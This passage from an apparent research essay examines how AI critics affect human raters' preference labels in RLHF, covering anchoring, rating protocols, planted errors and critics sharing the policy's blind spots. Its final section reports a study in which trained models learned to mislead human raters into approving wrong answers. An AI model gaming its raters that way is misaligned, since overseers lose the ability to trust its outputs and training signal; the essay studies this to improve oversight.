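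Errors in real datasets probably fall between these extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic collection, are wrong, and argues that errors are more common for complex or ambiguous prompts. In an example from *CleanRM* (2026), most people will agree which answer is better if one breaks an explicit instruction, but they may reasonably disagree if one is more practical and the other more empathetic. Disagreement pulls the win rate on ambiguous questions towards 50% without reversing the ranking, so an uneven error rate isn't a bias in itself. It could still make raters easier to sway, since a critic's bias overturns a small advantage most easily.

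### Results from automatic checkers

Researchers have studied reward errors in more depth for automatic checkers than for human raters. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study they describe, a model trained on mathematics improved its score on a standard test from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the checker reversed the reward on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But another model's training collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, so models don't always tolerate random errors.

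Wrong rejections by real checkers also reduce the trained model's performance. In another of the surveyed studies, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers corrected the checker's wrong rejections. The difference is modest, and it may be larger or smaller for a critic, whose false alarms affect the reward only if a rater believes them.

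### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Training methods that reduce the effect of random label errors may fail when the errors follow a feature such as length. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of flipped labels by adjusting how much each pair counts. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to length.

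Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the policy could easily reverse. It handled both types of error best, but each training step took roughly twice as much computing time as with a simpler method. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were therefore correct. A correct label that favours an unusual method might also look unstable, and giving it less weight would add to the critic's bias.

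Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy more strongly for moving away from its starting point generally failed to reduce the harm from wrong labels and sometimes lowered performance. Filtering out low-confidence labels helped with certain kinds of noise, but it would probably do little against a persuasive critic, because raters could be confident about the false alarms they had accepted.

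A developer could detect the bias with a small set of more trustworthy labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a similar problem, where a developer has a few human labels and many cheaper AI labels that may follow different preferences. With a critic, the developer could compare labels from assisted and unassisted raters, though experts would still have to check which differences were corrections. But *CleanRM* describes learning an accurate reward model from a few clean labels and many noisy ones as an open problem.

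Egashira and colleagues switched between their faulty checker and a perfect one during training. When wrong rewards had only stopped the model from improving, using the perfect checker in one training step out of ten mostly fixed the problem. When wrong rewards had caused performance to collapse, the perfect checker was needed in every second step. Expert labels are expensive, so a developer could more easily afford the first schedule.

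A developer who knows which feature the critic penalises can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest adjustment to the reward that stops training from making sycophancy more common. A developer could use the same approach to add a bonus for recursive answers, but only if they can detect recursion reliably and know how large the critic's effect is. Shapira and colleagues derive the sycophancy correction but do not test it in training.

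### The step that McAleese and colleagues assumed

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT leads to a better policy. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting labels will improve the policy. They say that an ideal evaluation would compare policies trained with and without critique assistance for the contractors, but that this was too expensive. No published study appears to have made this comparison with human raters.

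There is some evidence for the assumption. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared methods of labelling preferences by how often they agreed with a set of trusted human labels:

| Method | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| People working with language models | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with relevant labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

AI help can therefore make labels more accurate, most clearly for questions with a factual answer. But these models helped with fact-checking and domain knowledge, which is a broader role than criticising answers. The agreement rates also don't show whether the remaining errors were scattered or concentrated in cases that shared a feature. The paper reports that different language models had strong biases of their own when labelling.

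Critiques can also help a reward model directly. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), the reward model received a model-written critique of each answer before scoring it, and one high-quality critique helped about as much as 40 ordinary preference pairs. In this design, though, no rater can reject a false alarm before it reaches the reward model.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to the missing test in their 2026 debate-training experiments because they trained a policy on judgements made with a critic's help, but the judge was a language model. In a separate run, they kept the answering model fixed and rewarded the critic using the known correct answers. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore correctly identify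 a sound answer and still fail to get it the right label.

Researchers could test the assumption with people by training one policy on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels for the same pairs of answers. Experts who had seen no critiques would compare the two policies' new answers. To measure how much of any difference came from false alarms, the researchers could train a third policy on the assisted labels after experts had corrected every accepted false alarm. They would also need to compare the methods, length and hedging of the answers, since a policy can stop using a correct method without becoming less accurate on the test.

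## Rating protocols that keep raters from anchoring on the critic

A critic's false alarm affects the policy only if a rater acts on it. Developers can therefore limit the damage by changing what raters see, when they see it, and what they must do before a critique can affect the label. Each change blocks only some of the routes to a wrong judgement described earlier.

### Evidence without a verdict

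A developer can show raters the material behind a verdict without showing the verdict itself. Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this idea with their fact-checking assistant, whose output could be separated into web search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning about each claim in the sentence, a judgement, and a confidence level. They divided online raters into ten groups. One group worked alone, eight saw different combinations of these parts, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite judgements. Each group had an average of 72 raters, who rated about 36 sentences each.

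The main analysis covers the 280 low-confidence sentences mentioned earlier. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of them, so copying it was a poor strategy.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
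| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing outputs | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 67.3% in its statistical appendix and 69.3% in a figure caption, but only 67.3% fits the split between the two kinds of sentence. The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row.

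Showing raters evidence alone helped them when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The evidence reduced the searching they had to do without giving them a conclusion to copy. Showing them reasoning and a judgement helped even more when the assistant was right, but they did about 16 points worse when it was wrong. All assisted raters had been warned that the information could mislead them, so warnings alone are weak protection.

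The harm from showing reasoning with a judgement is well established statistically (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain (p = 0.023), because the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 19% of the time.

The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. If these effects held elsewhere, showing the assistant's reasoning and judgement would work better than showing only evidence once the assistant was right on roughly three quarters of items. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But the assistant alone was more accurate than the raters on those sentences, so a developer would gain little by asking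 people.

Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the assistant. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the assistant had got wrong, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% accurate without it. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgement still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. Vasconcelos et al. had found that a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, so the effect of paying more may depend on the task.

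Every form of assistance slowed raters, and search results alone slowed them the most. In a later wave, when raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1% and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included the confidence level, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. This may be because practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the assistant helped them little while its mistakes still misled them.

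*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) found that showing people retrieved sources avoided over-reliance in general fact-checking. Jain and colleagues compare their own result with this finding. Their experiment was a harder test because it used sentences on which the assistant was unsure and often wrong.

For code, the evidence is a test result, such as the output of `window_sums`, the correct function from the first section. The critic could still mislead raters by choosing an input that the question rules out, such as k = 0.

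### Judging before seeing the critique

Under a judge-first protocol, the rater records a judgement before seeing the critique and may revise that judgement afterwards. The critique can't influence the first judgement, and if the two differ, the rater has a reason to ask why.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 online participants photographs of meals and asking them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, interventions that push people to think analytically when making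 a decision.

When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment supports making people think first but does not show that they need to record a judgement.

Overall accuracy on this step was almost the same with immediate suggestions (56%) and forcing designs (57%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the benefit when the AI was wrong. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chooses the protocol raters prefer could choose the least protective one.

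*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the order of human and AI judgments with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists reviewed 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. An AI system gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information immediately, and the other eight saw it after making provisional diagnoses.

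The radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged before seeing them. On findings where experts usually agree, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate flags and 90% with judging first, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging first did not lengthen the task.

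The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The experts in the *EduPanel* experiment also scored first and seldom revised their scores. Having raters judge first can therefore preserve their mistakes as well as their correct judgements.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that asking people to verify an AI's proposal triggers anchoring, but that rating blind leaves experts without support, so they make many errors. She proposes that experts decide what information a good answer needs and use AI only to check whether each answer contains it. Under this arrangement, a critic could not invent a requirement, as some code reviewers do, but it could still misreport whether an answer meets one.

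If raters choose a preference label before reading the critique and again afterwards, the developer can also store both labels and see which ones changed. However, raters may put less effort into a judgement they know they can revise, so the first label may not be as good as one from a rater working alone.

### Opposing critiques

A protocol can also show raters one critique that attacks an answer alongside one that defends it. This should make raters less likely to look for evidence on only one side, and show them that a confident tone proves little, since both critiques can sound confident.

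Showing raters opposing arguments about AI answers has had mixed results. In debate experiments, adding an opponent often helped judges who could not read the source text. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw opposing outputs did not over-rely on the assistant, but they also did not benefit when it was right. The two-sided explanations mentioned earlier had the same trade-off.

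This was a weak version of debate. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest display, and many may have ignored it.

A shorter alternative is to show raters the AI's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did this with brief explanations from GPT-5-mini, on questions where the model was least confident. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other subjects. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

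Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 points. When the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. A second suggestion may also be wrong, so these participants did not always have a correct argument to compare with the mistaken one. A critic assigned to defend an answer would at least present the case that the first critic left out.

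### Ruling on each claim

Raters can accept or reject each claim in a critique before giving an overall judgement. A true but minor complaint then does less to make a false one seem credible, and the developer can see which claims affected the label.

Separating the claims is probably not enough. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people given an AI model's recommendations predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or reliance, whether they saw the analyses one after another or all at once. Raters may need to do something with each claim, such as check it. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who were prompted to verify an AI's reading of a chest X-ray before accepting it did better than with the other displays tested.

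Checking each step also gives raters more chances to make mistakes. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) examined a workflow that showed people the intermediate steps behind AI advice. The workflow could help on hard tasks where the advice was misleading, but people who made mistakes at intermediate steps sometimes came to rely on the AI too little. A rater who wrongly rejects one claim could similarly dismiss the rest of a good critique.

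Some flaws are hard to see when a judgment is split into parts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions into smaller tasks, and people answered those on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not change on tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. The researchers suspect the smaller tasks covered the conversation's topic but not whether the AI was trying to deceive. After ruling on the claims, a rater should therefore reread the whole answer before choosing.

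The main drawback is time. A developer could reduce it by limiting the number of claims or by asking raters to rule only on those that could change the preference. By default, a claim should not count until the rater accepts it. Otherwise, an unchecked false alarm could stay in the review, as it could in CriticGPT's pre-filled forms.

### Hiding low-confidence critiques

A developer can withhold the critic's low-confidence claims so that raters don't anchor on them. Suppose a critic makes 70 high-confidence claims, of which 63 are true, and 30 low-confidence claims, of which 12 are true. Hiding the low-confidence claims raises precision from 75% to 90% and removes 18 false alarms, but it also hides 12 of the 75 real flaws the critic found.

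Relying on confidence works only if it separates true claims from false ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, accuracy rose with the assistant's confidence. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly across right and wrong answers. When they used confidence to choose between a person's answer and the model's, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

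A cut-off can also exaggerate small differences. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48% of findings with 60–65% confidence, which were flagged, but only 20% of those with 55–59%, which were not. Among radiologists who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The findings themselves therefore explain some of the jump, but the flag seems to have added a good deal. Radiologists could see the confidence level on both sides of the cut-off, so the experiment tested flags, not hidden critiques. If a developer hides a claim completely, the rater has even less reason to look for the flaw.

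Raters may take a missing critique as approval. To prevent this, the developer can tell them that the system sometimes withholds critiques, and can also withhold some high-confidence ones at random. A missing critique is then weaker evidence about the answer's quality. The answers whose critiques were randomly withheld can also serve as a control.

### Keeping some ratings unassisted

In an unassisted control, raters judge a random share of the answers without a critique. This shows how much the critic changes their judgements, though it doesn't prevent anchoring. For answers the critic has flagged, the control is an ongoing version of the better CriticGPT experiment suggested earlier, with experts checking a sample of the differences. With 400 unassisted ratings, the margin of error on the share marked down is at most about 5 percentage points.

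The unassisted control has to run at the same time as the assisted ratings. The practised raters studied by Jain and colleagues were right 70.0% of the time with the fullest display, while the unassisted group from the same wave was right 74.1% of the time, so the display lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. Comparison with the earlier unassisted figure of 67.3% would have wrongly suggested a gain of 2.7 points.

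The same problem affects one of the paper's main results. Jain and colleagues combined the assistant's verdicts where it was confident with people's majority votes on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3% with unassisted votes and 91.3% with votes from raters who saw evidence. But the unassisted votes came from the first wave, and raters who had already practiced could take part in the evidence study. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

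Raters who normally see critiques may carry habits into their unassisted work, as those in the study by Bulian and colleagues may have done. A developer should therefore also keep a small group of raters who never see critiques. These raters may miss real flaws in the answers they judge, although experts could review the most important answers.

### Planted errors as a running check

Unassisted controls measure the critic's total effect on labels, including the effect of its corrections. To test whether raters notice the critic's mistakes, a developer can regularly insert errors for which the right answer is known. Researchers who evaluate machine translation already do this, and one of their experiments also includes claim-by-claim review and an unassisted group.

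Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, worked with 21 professional translators who spoke German natively. Without assistance, raters marked each error in an English-to-German translation as minor or major, then scored the translation from 0 to 100. With assistance, they started from errors that a GPT-4-based system had already marked. They could keep, remove or resize each mark, change its severity, or add new marks. They then gave the final score without seeing a suggested number.

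The researchers chose a system that marks too many errors because they expected removing a false alarm to be faster than searching a whole translation for missed errors. This is plausible for professional translators working on short passages, but less plausible for raters who have to refute an invented bug. When the system had marked exactly one error, raters removed it in 28% of cases, so they did not accept everything.

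| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |

Raters who saw the AI's marks gave lower scores than the unassisted group, but this comparison doesn't establish whether the lower scores were more accurate. When the researchers used each group's scores to rank translation systems, the two rankings agreed about equally well with earlier expert evaluations. The AI-assisted ratings ranked a GPT-4 translator first, as did the GPT-4-based marking system on its own. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model. Such a bias could do more harm in RLHF than a general fall in scores, because it would favour some answers over others.

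To plant errors, the researchers damaged translations and made sure the AI did not mark the damage. In one example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI still marked a real error in the pronoun. Every 100 passages included 12 such checks. Raters also saw the undamaged version of each passage, in random order, so the researchers could compare the two ratings.

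| Result on damaged passages | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Rater gave the undamaged version a higher score | 86% | 76% |

Raters marked the planted errors more often with AI assistance than without it, even though the AI had not marked those errors. But assisted raters were less likely to score the undamaged version higher, perhaps because other AI marks had already lowered their opinion of it. A developer who used only one of these measures would be misled about whether assistance helped.

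Planted nonsense about squirrels tests attention more than judgement, and it represents only missed flaws. To test reactions to false alarms, developers also need to attach false claims to answers that experts have confirmed as sound, as Dong and colleagues did when they planted unfairly harsh scores. Raters should also see claims known to be true, because a rater who rejects every claim would catch every planted false alarm.

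Zouhar and colleagues also found that raters made about the same number of edits throughout the task, and concluded that raters did not learn to over-rely on the AI. Steady editing is reassuring, but raters could keep making routine edits while becoming less careful about difficult ones. Planting errors throughout the task is a more direct test of whether raters stay careful.

### How often to plant errors

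Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate, but it also changes how raters see the critic. Zouhar and colleagues found that raters accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before one with a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. The experiment doesn't show how long this suspicion lasted. If it lasts, planting errors often could make raters reject good critiques.

Suppose a critic is wrong in 5% of its critiques. If a developer replaces 12 in every 100 with planted errors, about 16% of the critiques raters see will be wrong. Raters would then have much more reason to doubt the critic than they would without the planted errors, so the measured catch rate may overstate how often they catch the critic's ordinary mistakes.

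A developer who uses very few plants, on the other hand, learns little about any one rater. If a rater sees 12 plants and catches about 70%, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who catches almost none, but not to rank competent raters. Pooling results from ten such raters reduces the group's margin to about 8 points. If 2% of critiques are plants, a rater would need to review 600 critiques to see 12 plants, which takes 12 days at 50 a day.

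No study described here establishes the best rate for planting errors. It is reasonable to plant them often during training and whenever the critic changes, then drop to one or two in every hundred and pool the results across raters. The developer can also compare how often raters accept ordinary critiques before and after the drop. If they accept far more and catch a smaller share of the planted errors, the earlier checks were probably keeping them more alert than they will be in normal work.

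### What raters may be told

Dong and colleagues kept their planted errors secret, which avoids turning the task into a search for them. But secrecy also means people don't know that the researchers are deliberately misleading them. That may be acceptable in a short study with a later explanation, but it is harder to justify in a permanent job.

For routine work, a developer can tell raters in advance that some critiques contain planted errors, without saying which ones or how many. Raters may then check every critique more carefully, which is useful as long as they don't start rejecting good ones. Any accuracy rate the developer gives for the critic should account for the planted errors. The developer can show raters the correct answers at the end of a session, so that they can learn from the explanations without finding out where the next planted error is.

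The developer should also be cautious about cutting a rater's pay for missing a planted error. Dong and colleagues excluded planted scores when the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score. If experts can't agree that a planted claim is false, a rater who accepts it may be right.

### A complete protocol

These parts can be combined into one procedure for comparing two AI answers. The table separates steps that researchers have tested on AI answers, including machine translations, from those borrowed from other tasks.

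| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First judgement | The rater compares the answers without help and records a preference. | **Borrowed** from experiments with meals and X-rays |
| 2. Evidence | The rater sees test results or source quotations for both answers, without a verdict. | **Tested on AI answers** by Jain and colleagues, but it helped only less practised raters |
| 3. Claims | The rater sees the critic's more confident claims and accepts, rejects or leaves each one undecided. | Claim-by-claim editing **tested on AI translations** by Zouhar and colleagues; hiding claims by confidence is **untested** |
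| 4. Final judgement | The rater rereads both answers and keeps or changes the preference. The developer stores both judgements. | **Borrowed**, like step 1 |
| 5. Defence | If the preference has changed, a second critic defends the answer that lost, and the rater decides again. | Opposing arguments **tested on AI answers** with mixed results; using them only after a change is **untested** |
| 6. Controls | A random tenth of comparisons end after step 1, and some raters never see critiques. | Separate unassisted groups **tested on AI answers**; mixing assisted and unassisted work in this way is **untested** |
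| 7. Planted errors | Some critiques miss a known flaw or make a false claim about a sound answer. | Missed flaws **tested on AI translations**; false alarms **borrowed** from ratings of teaching videos |
| 8. Audit | Experts check a sample of changed preferences. The developer removes comparisons with planted errors from the training data. | **Untested** as part of this procedure |

Suppose a rater compares `window_sums` with a broken version that leaves out the final sum. The rater first prefers the correct function, then sees that, for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, 6 with k = 2, it returns 5, 4, 5, 8 while the broken version returns 5, 4, 5. When the critic claims that the longer result comes from an off-by-one error, the rater can add the last two numbers, 2 and 6, and confirm that the final 8 belongs there. If the critic still persuades the rater to switch, the second critic can point out that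 the 8 is correct, and the experts can use the stored labels to decide where to look.

The steps could also interfere with each other. A rater who has already made a judgement may ignore the evidence, and a defence shown only after a rater changes their mind could discourage good corrections. Before adopting the whole procedure, a developer could randomly assign raters to versions with one step missing and have experts compare the resulting labels. If that is too expensive, the developer could sensibly start with steps 1, 4 and 6, which need no second critic and would show whether the existing critic changes labels enough to justify the other steps.

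## When assistance moves the point of failure from the policy to the critic

Unassisted controls and expert checks can tell a developer how a critic changes raters' judgements. To decide whether to keep using it, the developer has to weigh two effects: assisted raters catch more flawed answers, but they also wrongly reject more sound ones. If *b* is the share of answers that are flawed, then

> change in accuracy = *b* × gain in flawed answers caught − (1 − *b*) × rise in sound answers rejected

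With an illustrative gain of 18 percentage points and a rise of 6, the result depends on how good the policy is:

| Flawed answers | Points gained from flaws caught | Points lost to wrongful rejections | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 3.0 | +6.0 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.4 | −3.6 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 5.7 | −4.8 |

Assistance improves accuracy only if the share of flawed answers is above

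> break-even share = rise ÷ (gain + rise)

which is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%, in this example. If training reduces the policy's flawed answers from 50% to 10%, the same critic goes from helping raters to harming them.

A gain of 18 points is realistic, since critiques raised detection of planted flaws by 18 points in the test by Saunders and colleagues and by 17 in the one by Bulian and colleagues. Neither test included sound answers, so the rise in wrongful rejections is unknown. The break-even share would be 10% if wrongful rejections rose by 2 points and 50% if they rose by 18.

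The formula treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If accepting a flawed answer does three times as much damage as rejecting a sound one, the gain triples and the break-even share falls from 25% to 10%.

The gain and the rise can also change as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges were much worse at detecting stronger models' errors, but only slightly more likely to accept their correct answers. If subtler errors halved the gain to 9 points, the break-even share would increase to 40% while flawed answers became rarer. But unassisted raters would probably miss more of the subtle errors too, so the gain might not shrink.

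Preference labels add a further problem because they compare two answers. If the share of the policy's answers that are flawed falls from half to a tenth, the share of random pairs with two sound answers rises from 25% to 81%. These pairs contain no real flaw to catch, so the critic can affect the label only by raising a minor point or a false alarm. As the policy improves, more labels therefore come from close comparisons, where, as described earlier, a biased critic can most easily sway the result against an unusual but correct method.

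### Checking a claim and finding a flaw

The case for critics depends on reported flaws being easier to check than to find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AI models in both roles. Its system, OSVerify, uses a proposer to list possible errors in a solution and a validator to classify each one as not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

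The researchers measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5. On research-level mathematics, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. This supports the assumption that a single proposed error is easier to judge than a whole solution, although some of the difference may be because many of the proposed errors were easy to dismiss.

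Other proposed errors were hard to dismiss. On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, OSVerify rejected 70% of invalid solutions when it was allowed to reject up to 5% of valid ones. Repeated votes on whole solutions rejected 38% under the same limit. But when the researchers allowed no wrongful rejections, OSVerify could not reject any invalid solutions either. At least one valid solution must have had a proposed error that the validator rated as highly as any real one.

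Training the validator to tell serious errors from minor and invented ones raised the figure from zero to 86%. Dismissing false claims therefore seems to be a skill that not every checker has, and human raters may need to practice it too.

How hard a claim is to check depends on what it says. As the off-by-one example in the first section showed, running the code can settle a claim about a particular input. If the critic says only that a function "fails on some lists", one failing list would confirm the claim. Rejecting it with certainty takes more than passing tests, because the rater has to establish that the function works on every permitted list. That may be harder than the original task of looking for a bug.

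Zhou and colleagues found that their AI judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to detect wrong answers had no clear relationship with difficulty. This fits how solutions are checked, since a judge can reject one after seeing a single mistake but needs confidence in every step to accept it.

Judging an answer can be harder than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, a writer needs to produce only one, while a judge has to decide whether the particular answer they are given is correct. A rater might easily write a working loop but struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar recursive version is sound. The paper notes that judging is not always harder, since anyone can check whether a number is odd even though there are infinitely many odd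 numbers.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more optimistic result. When three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But the two shares would be equal for a model that accepted all of its own steps, so the result shows only that checking was better than blind acceptance.

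When checking is hard, a critic gives the rater a new task they can fail at. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist used an AI verifier on mathematical arguments and had to sort its real objections from false ones, such as demands for unnecessary generality. The economist writes that this sorting "is itself a point of failure I did not measure", but considers it more dangerous when the verifier raises no objections, because failing to refute a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true.

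### What training leaves behind

So far, we have treated the policy's flaws as fixed. In RLHF, however, training rewards the policy for outputs that pass review by the critic and rater together, so it removes the flaws they catch and leaves the ones they miss.

A hypothetical example shows how this can change the critic's value. The critic can detect 90 of every 100 flaws in the policy's answers. Raters catch 95% of the flaws it reports but only 40% of those it misses, because its silence reassures them. Without a critic, they would catch 70% of both kinds. Training then removes 95% of the flaws the critic can detect and half of those it can't.

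| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the critic can detect | 90 | 4.5 |
| Flaws the critic misses | 10 | 5 |
| Critic's recall | 90% | 47% |
| Flaws that assisted raters catch | 89.5% | 66% |
| Flaws that unassisted raters would catch | 70% | 70% |

The critic has helped remove more than 90% of the flaws, but it now makes raters slightly worse at finding the rest, even before counting false alarms. The drop from 70% to 40% is an assumption, though radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier missed many more cancers when an AI system failed to flag them.

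A critic's test score from before the policy is trained is therefore weak evidence of how the critic will perform afterwards. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that good accuracy on a fixed benchmark is no substitute for testing automatic evaluators on answers from a policy that has trained against them. A developer can retrain the critic on the new answers, but needs experts or unassisted raters to find the flaws that the old critic missed.

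Assistance can also spread one critic's mistakes to the labels of every rater who reads its critiques. These shared errors do much more damage than scattered ones, as explained in the section on preference labels.

### Blind spots shared with the policy

The critic is particularly likely to miss a flaw if it would have made the same mistake as the policy. Developers often have good reason to build both from the same or similar models, but then the two may have learned the same false fact or may misread a question in the same way.

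Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than chance would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure were 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity would be 0.5. The paper's measure refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers.

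In one study, nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The link between similarity and higher marks remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

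Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If this continues, critics will share more of the policy's blind spots just as raters come to depend on them more. But the study is correlational and measured similarity on multiple-choice questions. Its judges also gave verdicts without a human rater, so it doesn't show how often a related critic would mislead a person.

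Using a critic from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of AI judge. Part of that correlation may come from the human labels the judges were scored against, since two judges that disagree with a doubtful label will both be marked wrong. The paper couldn't separate this from other explanations, such as shared training data.

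A critic's main error can also change when the policy becomes stronger than the critic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models. A critic that at first misses mistakes it shares with the policy could therefore end up objecting to correct answers that it would have got wrong. By then most of the policy's answers may be correct, which is when false alarms do the most harm.

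### Unassisted raters can be misled too

These dangers justify dropping the critic only if raters do better without it, and a policy can also learn to exploit unassisted raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 experienced student programmers ten minutes to judge each program. The raters could read the story or run the program.

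After training, raters approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows how this affected the raters' judgement of wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
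| Stories | Model trained on general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

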